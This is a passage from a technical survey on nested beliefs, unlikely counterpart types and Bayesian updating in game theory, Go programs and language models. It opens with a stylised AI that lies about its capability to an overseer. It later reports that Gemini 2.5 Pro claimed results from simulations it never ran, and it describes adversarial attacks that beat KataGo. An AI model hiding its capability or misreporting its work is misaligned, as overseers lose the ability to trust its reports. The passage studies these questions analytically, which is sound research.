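The AI also thinks that its version is common knowledge, but the human knows the truth and knows that the AI is mistaken. The AI therefore reports "low" even when its capability is high. The human sees the lie and doesn't deploy the AI, although the human would have accepted an honest AI at either level of capability.

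No common prior fits these beliefs, because the AI is certain of the wrong game in both subjective models. A prior that produced this certainty would have to give the true game zero probability, and the human could not become certain of the true game by updating from that prior.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists under mild conditions, but it can involve absurd expectations. The human is certain of the true game, so the human's expected payoff doesn't depend on what their strategy prescribes in the game the AI imagines. An equilibrium can therefore have the human in that imagined game deploy at random, even though the AI has good reason to expect a rational human.

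Their alternative, *recursive best response*, cuts the hierarchy off at a finite depth and solves it from the bottom up. With three levels, it works like this:

1. At the bottom, the AI thinks the human expects a truthful report. The imagined human should then deploy the AI exactly when it reports "low".
2. The AI's best response to this imagined human is to report "low" every time.
3. The real human predicts this, looks at the AI's actual capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

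At each step, a fixed policy replaces a belief, so the next agent up faces an ordinary decision problem. The result depends on the assumption at the bottom, which no lower level justifies. Suppose the AI instead thought that the human expected "low" regardless of capability. The human would then learn nothing from a low report and would deploy, since the expected value of deploying would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. But this human would assign probability zero to a high report, so their response to one is undefined. Without that response, the AI can't work out whether hiding its capability is worthwhile.

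The paper imposes a condition called *open-mindedness* so that every agent has an action for every situation. For each situation an agent could face in a given model, the agent must give positive probability to at least one model in which it could face that situation. This is much weaker than full support on the set of models. The AI in the example gives the true game zero probability but still satisfies the condition, because it sees only its own capability before reporting, and it also sees this in the game it imagines. It would violate the condition if the human might first send it a notice saying "this is an honesty test" and it had ruled out every model with such notices.

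However, open-mindedness doesn't fully solve the problem, because its formal definition only requires an observation to be among the values that an agent's inputs can take in a model, not to have positive probability there. The unexpected high report meets this requirement, but Bayes' rule still gives zero divided by zero. The imagined human would need a backup belief, such as the second level of an LPS, to respond to the report.

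### When a cutoff changes the prediction

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an agent with a finite depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. This may matter even when the depth is large. The classic example is Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989.

Two agents each choose A or B. The state is ordinary with probability 0.8 and special otherwise (all numbers here are illustrative). Both agents get 1 if they both choose A in the ordinary state or both choose B in the special state. An agent that chooses B alone loses 2, and all other outcomes are worth 0. Only the first agent sees the state. If it is special, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message, the second agent's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.01 probability of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each agent then sees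 how many messages its own computer sent.

If the special state were common knowledge, both agents could safely choose B. After exchanging many messages, both know that the state is special, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. But there is only one equilibrium in which the first agent chooses A in the ordinary state, and in that equilibrium both agents choose A no matter how many messages they have exchanged.

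A second agent that has received nothing is nearly certain that the state is ordinary, so it chooses A. If a first agent sent one message and got no reply, either its message got lost, or the message arrived and the reply got lost. The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 0.5025, because the second requires one message to get through. If the message got lost, the second agent will choose A. Choosing B therefore has an expected payoff of at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, while choosing A gives 0, so the first agent also chooses A. The same reasoning applies to a second agent that sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, and so on for any number of messages.

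An agent that stopped reasoning after four levels of belief and treated the special state as common knowledge would choose B after a long exchange. It would nearly always earn 1 instead of 0 if the other agent had the same cutoff, but it would lose 2 if the other agent followed the whole argument. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a real player who saw 17 on the screen would still choose A.

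Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that this sensitivity is widespread. They call an action *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief compatible with everybody being rational, everybody expecting this, and so on. They assume that the possible payoffs vary enough for every action to be dominant in some state. Then for any type, any action rationalizable for it, and any finite number of levels, there is another type whose beliefs are almost identical up to that level but for which this action is the *only* rationalizable one. So an observer who knows an agent's beliefs to the hundredth level still can't rule out any of its rationalizable actions. If the agent has only one rationalizable action, a deep enough cutoff doesn't change the prediction.

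The chain of reasoning in the mail game starts from the ordinary state, which both agents have ruled out after a few messages. That state still affects their choices only because, at some level of belief about each other's beliefs, they cannot be sure it has been ruled out. A designer who removes a far-fetched possibility from an agent's model may therefore also remove the starting point of such reasoning.

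Experiments suggest that people rarely follow these chains far. In a game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0. In the first round, Nagel's players picked about 37 on average, and many picked numbers near 33 or 22. Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated in 2004 that an average of about 1.5 steps fits behaviour in many games.

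These steps count rounds of best response, which aren't quite the same as levels of belief about facts. They also don't measure how far a person *could* reason. Someone who can take ten steps should still pick about 22 if the others take one, and a player who picks 0 will lose to them. An agent therefore needs a depth of reasoning that suits its counterpart. One trained on people may need only two or three levels, but it may need more against another machine.

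### Testing language models on nested beliefs

Researchers usually test nested beliefs in language models with stories followed by questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the key is?" They call this a second-order question because it contains two verbs of belief. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, argue that this count exaggerates what most tests measure. For example, if four people watch somebody move a cake, and all know that the others are watching, then the fourth-order question "Where does the first think the second thinks the third thinks the fourth thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?"

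They propose a stricter measure, the *effective order*. Suppose Amy puts a key in a box while Ben watches. Ben leaves, Amy moves the key to a drawer, and Ben secretly sees this through the window. What Amy believes depends on the second event, so she thinks the key is in the drawer. What she thinks Ben believes depends on the first event, so she thinks Ben would look in the box. For a question about a chain of $k$ people, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief of the first $j$ of them. The effective order is the number of different events:

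$$r=\big|\{s_1,\dots,s_k\}\big|.$$

The effective order here is 2, the same as the full order of the question. If Ben had stayed in the room, one event would have determined both beliefs, and the effective order would be 1.

By this measure, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, are fourth-order. For 85 per cent of the 120, the correct answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's true location. You et al. also examined a test on which Street et al. had reported that language models match adult humans. No statement above the third of the test's published levels had full effective order, and some of the stories stated the nested belief outright.

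The paper's own benchmark, HOPTOM, has 200 questions at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
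| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

When the same four models could think at length before answering, they averaged 60.5 per cent at the fourth order and 57.9 per cent at the fifth. The low scores in the table therefore reflect the limits of answering in a single pass more than the limits of the models' overall ability. The slight rise from fourth to fifth order for two of the models may also be an artefact, because the answer to the deepest question in HOPTOM usually comes from one of the first events in the story, and a model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right.

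People also struggled in a small pilot, correctly answering only 6.7 per cent of fourth-order questions, compared with 41.7 per cent of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. But the pilot used just three stories, and participants couldn't reread them while answering, so it is a poor basis for comparing people with models.

To find out where models go wrong, You and colleagues studied two smaller models whose internals they could access, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At the fourth order, 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that determined the answer to the full question made the right answer far less likely. When it answered a shorter question instead, hiding that paragraph had little effect, and hiding the one that determined the shorter question's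 answer usually had the most. These models seem to work through only some of the levels of belief before answering.

Software can track the nested beliefs instead. In a method called HOPTRACE, the language model only lists the events, who learned of each one, and who knew that they had learned of it. An ordinary program then looks up the latest event that settles each part of the question. On the written stories, the four models averaged 70.3 per cent at the fourth order and 81.0 per cent at the fifth with this method, compared with 39.3 and 34.8 per cent when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers supplied correct lists for 90 of the questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the errors on those questions had come from the models' lists.

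The lookup takes at most one search per level, whereas the I-POMDP had to solve 625 planning problems at level 4. Much of this difference comes from what HOPTRACE leaves out. Every belief in these stories is certain, so the program never has to track several models of Ben at once. You et al. leave uncertainty and partial trust for future work. A model could score perfectly on HOPTOM and still be unable to represent an Amy who thinks it possible but very unlikely that Ben looked through the window. Answering the questions also doesn't require the model to choose an action, and language models that negotiate often fail to act on beliefs they can state correctly.

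## Do trained systems keep unlikely types open?

A trained system can keep an unlikely type open in three ways. Its output can give every action a positive probability, its internal belief can give every type some weight, and its behaviour can change when it meets an agent of an unlikely type. None of these properties guarantees the others.

Suppose a network forecasts whether a counterpart's next delivery will be late. If it answers 0.1 after every history, it always gives both outcomes a positive probability, but its forecast stays the same even after twenty late deliveries in a row. Another network may correctly estimate that the counterpart is hostile and still give it confidential data. Similarly, some of the language models that negotiated prices gained almost nothing from having the correct posterior.

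Behaviour is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher could train the forecasting network on a pool in which one counterpart in 10,000 is hostile. In the earlier example, a hostile counterpart is nine times as likely as a friendly one to deliver late, so an ideal forecast passes 0.5 after five late deliveries in a row. A network that needs many more gives the hostile type too little weight. The available experiments on Go programs, unfamiliar teammates and language models are less direct tests.

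### What softmax and log loss guarantee

Softmax makes each action's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so every action with a finite logit gets a positive probability unless rounding makes it zero. This is true even of an untrained network with random parameters, so a positive probability is no evidence that a network has learned anything about types. A softmax over a list of types likewise gives every listed type a positive output, but it doesn't ensure that this output rises when the evidence favours the type.

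What the network learns depends on its training penalty, which is usually *log loss*, the same negative logarithm that trains a classifier of types. If outcome $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the training cases and the network gives it probability $q_i$, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i.$$

The penalty for an outcome that occurs in training grows without limit as its probability $q_i$ approaches zero. An outcome that never occurs adds nothing to the penalty, so the network can lower its $q_i$ without penalty and give that probability to outcomes that do occur. The slope of the average penalty with respect to the logit $\ell_i$ is $q_i-p_i$, which equals $q_i$ for an outcome that never occurs, since $p_i=0$. Training therefore keeps lowering the logit in smaller and smaller steps, and the probability shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

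The pool of training partners therefore acts as a prior. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) describes this for language models. If the training text is a mixture over hidden "concepts" $z$, the ideal prediction of the next word is

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\int p(x_{t+1}\mid z)\,p(z\mid x_{1:t})\,dz.$$

When a system infers counterparts' types instead of concepts, the prior is each type's share of the training pool. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a Bayesian predictor adapts faster than any other on average over the training distribution. This is true by the definition of Bayesian optimality, and it guarantees nothing about a type missing from the pool.

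However, leaving a type out of the pool differs slightly from giving it a prior of zero. If every training counterpart is friendly, three late deliveries in a row still occur once in 1,000 tries, and these cases teach the network to keep forecasting 0.1. Twenty in a row would occur once in $10^{20}$, so the network never trains on that history. A Bayesian agent that had ruled out hostile counterparts would still forecast 0.1 after those twenty, but the network's forecast depends on how it generalises from other histories and could be sensible or absurd.

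Real language models also only approximate the ideal predictor. One way to check them is the *martingale property*, which requires a Bayesian forecast to equal the average of the forecasts that could follow the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one training counterpart in 100 is hostile, and the ideal forecast of a late delivery starts at 10.8 per cent. It rises to 16.7 per cent after a late delivery and falls to 10.1 per cent after a punctual one. Weighting these forecasts by their probabilities, 0.108 and 0.892, gives 10.8 per cent again. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass such tests. For example, their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, whereas in the delivery case only the number of late deliveries should matter.

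How often something appears in training data can also influence a model's answer when the evidence alone should settle it. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024) considers a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Each input has only one correct output, so it shouldn't matter how common that output is in ordinary text, but the paper argues that language models will still lean towards common outputs. If the same is true of types, a model may be slow to recognise a rare type even after decisive evidence.

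### Why no action promotes a lower level

An agent with a lexicographic probability system (LPS) keeps its first level until something happens to which that level gave probability zero. One type with a softmax policy at the first level is enough to prevent this, even if every other type there rules the counterpart's actions out. If $\theta$ is that type and $\pi$ its policy, the first level gives a sequence of actions $b_1,\dots,b_n$ a probability of at least

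$$p_1(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(b_t\mid h_{t-1},\theta),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history before action $b_t$. Every factor is positive, so the second level can only break ties for as long as the relationship lasts. This conclusion is a deduction from the update rule, not an experimental result.

If an action's logit is 20 below that of the action the type nearly always takes, its probability is about $2\times10^{-9}$. A hundred such actions in a row have a probability of about $10^{-869}$, and the agent still keeps its first level. In 64-bit arithmetic, the stored product would round to zero at the 38th action, and the agent would switch levels only because of that rounding.

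A designer can restore strict surprises by *masking* an action (setting its logit to minus infinity). If the friendly type's policy masks "leak the data", a leak promotes the second level as before. The designer has to decide in advance which actions a friendly counterpart could never take, since training won't produce exact zeros.

### Go programs and opponents they never trained with

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, so almost all of its training opponents were like itself.

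Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit this. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then capturing the ring. Human experts can learn this *cyclic attack* and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

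KataGo lost to an unfamiliar adversary that isn't a strong player in general. The project's page *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat the adversary convincingly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversary predicted his moves with a model of KataGo, but the researchers expected it to lose even with an accurate model of him.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions that arise in the attack, 0.08 per cent in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a per cent. This training worked against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without searching ahead.

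In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two of their own against newly trained adversaries. One of their defences alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often the new adversaries won. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

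| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from known attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
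| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped the defender in some cases. *Beyond the Board* reports that the 65 per cent in the first row fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits, and that the separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. But the attacks took relatively little computation. The "gift" adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones that KataGo can't win back because of a rule against repeating positions. Training this adversary took 6 per cent of the computation used to train its victim.

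Adding examples of one attack to KataGo's training protected it from that attack, but not from variants that look almost the same to a human. This is what one would expect if the training pool acts as a prior. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

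The transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional design wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore. The KataGo project switched its self-play to transformers in August 2026, so the published attacks all concern older networks. The transformer's earlier defeat gives little reason to expect the new design alone to fix the weakness.

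The Go results are evidence about behaviour more than about beliefs. KataGo doesn't keep a belief about what type of opponent it faces, and a perfect player wouldn't need one, because both players can see the whole board. KataGo failed because it misjudged a position that only an unfamiliar opponent would steer the game into. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* discusses the attack and asks whether KataGo had just "one or two bugs" or whether a new adversary would always find another exploit. The later defeats make the second possibility look more likely, at least with the defences tried so far. KataGo's network gives every legal move a positive probability, including the moves that beat it, so positive probabilities alone don't guarantee good play.

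Researchers have developed other ways to find such failures and widen the pool. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an adversary, for situations in which an agent plays badly. It also describes MAESTRO, which chooses a training environment and an opponent together, because an opponent may expose a weakness only in certain environments.

### Unfamiliar teammates

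Mirsky and colleagues report that agents trained together often learn to work well as a team in ways that make them worse with teammates they haven't seen. The jointly trained cooks in the last section are an example.

In a common test called *zero-shot coordination*, researchers train separate populations of agents on the same task, then pair agents from different populations. To prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, they may vary its training partners with genetic algorithms, change the partners' rewards, or add a term to the training objective that favours diversity.

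Success in these tests doesn't show that an agent would cope with a hostile counterpart. The definition of ad hoc teamwork rules out hostile types, because all agents share an objective and any other goals they have must not conflict with it. Many of the methods also start from a uniform prior over the listed types, so no listed type starts out unlikely. And an agent may succeed with a stranger without needing to recognise the stranger's type, because its policy works with almost anyone.

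### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how language models learn a user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learns which one the same simulated user preferred. Each user strongly or weakly likes or dislikes each feature, or has no preference about it. There are 624 possible users, few enough that the researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian posterior and compare the models with an ideal assistant.

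They tested eight released models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, and most improved little after the first round. Prompting the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds didn't help much. The researchers then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One method trained the model to give the correct answer in every round. The other, which they call *Bayesian teaching*, trained it to copy the ideal assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones. The table shows how often the recommendations matched the user's choice. Random guessing would score 33 per cent.

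| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, as released | 37% | 37% |
| People (with 48 of the 624 users) | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Training on the ideal assistant's guesses works better than training on correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Each guess depends only on the evidence so far, whereas the correct answer also depends on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet. In theory, training on correct answers should lead to the same predictions, because the Bayesian posterior minimizes log loss. With ten training conversations per user it didn't, so a network trained on a given pool won't necessarily learn the prior that the pool implies.

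The improvement carried over to other tasks without further training. In final rounds, the Bayesian-taught Gemma chose the right hotel 66 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, and the right product in a web shop 73 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent.

In a further test on the choices of 500 real people, the original models did well after a single round but still didn't improve with more. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictable preferences, such as a liking for cheap flights. A model can therefore do well on average without adapting to individuals, while failing those with unusual preferences.

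The ideal assistant did worse with real people than the Bayesian-taught models did. It judges each possible set of preferences by whether the user's choice is compatible with it, but people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. If the assistant treats an incompatible choice as impossible, one careless choice that conflicts with the user's true preferences rules them out permanently.

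The study shows that training can improve updating, but it doesn't test unlikely types. In the main experiment, every simulated user was equally common, so each began with a probability of 1/624.

More recent models do much better when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave five models descriptions of eight fictional classes of protein, a prior over the classes, and the probabilities of different test results. The models then chose experiments and updated their probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, all five ended up giving the correct class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified the class as well as the ideal program.

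A harder version required simulation to find the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never carried out. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program.

These tasks supplied the prior and the likelihoods, so they mainly tested calculation. An agent facing a stranger has to work out both for itself. This may partly explain why the leading models' beliefs didn't improve during the price negotiations that Zhang and colleagues ran.

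Another of Filbry and colleagues' tests, a game of twenty questions about animals, had no fixed list of possibilities. The model kept a list of candidates and could remove or add animals after each answer. Adding animals that weren't on the first list isn't possible under strict Bayesian updating. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B kept its probabilities mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

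Near-perfect scores in the protein task still don't show that a model keeps very unlikely classes open. The researchers measured error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the exact posterior $p$ with the model's stated one, $q$:

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}.$$

The measured error would be infinite if a model gave zero probability to a class that the exact posterior left possible. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers raised every stated probability below one in a million to that value. Suppose the exact posterior gives a class a probability of one in 10,000 and the model rules it out. The measured error is then only about 0.0004, too small to notice in an average, even though no later evidence could correct the mistake under Bayes' rule.

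### Stated beliefs and the beliefs that drive choices

The probability a model states may not come from a lasting belief. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule of probability they tested. For instance, a model might give 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another that excludes it. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that calls a hostile counterpart "possible but very unlikely" in one conversation may therefore give a different answer in the next.

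A model's stated beliefs can also be better than its choices. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as how much the user cares about price, on a scale from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from the answers were generally more accurate than those the model made directly, so the model had information about the user that it didn't fully use. Cui and Lin's negotiator had a similar gap between its stated beliefs and its choices.

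In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside the flight models by training probes to read the user's preferences from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The probes worked from about layer 15 onwards, and they recovered the correct posterior more accurately from the Bayesian-taught version than from the version trained on correct answers.

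They then changed the belief to see whether the recommendation would change too. They averaged the activations from 500 cases in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and blended this average into the activations for another conversation. The score averages cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and cases where it shouldn't, so a model unaffected by the change would score about 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the other scored 0.52, although the probes had found beliefs in both. In the upper layers, the probes could still detect the belief, but changing it no longer had any effect.

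Part of the difference comes from how the models turn beliefs into choices. When the researchers calculated recommendations from the decoded beliefs, agreement with the ideal assistant rose by 0.09 for the model trained on correct answers but by only 0.02 for the Bayesian-taught model, which was already using nearly all the information the probes could find.

This is good evidence that a trained network can act on an internal belief about a user's type, although the belief was spread over many positions and layers, and changing it in only one place had no effect. But the flight task can't show whether very unlikely types have any weight in that belief. A flight's value to the user is the sum of its features $o_k$ multiplied by the user's preferences $\theta_k$, so its expected value depends only on the average of each preference:

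$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k o_k\theta_k\Big]=\sum_k o_k\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_k].$$

Preferences range from −1 to 1, so moving a probability of one in a million from one end of the scale to the other would change the average by 0.000002. The model's recommended flight would almost always stay the same.
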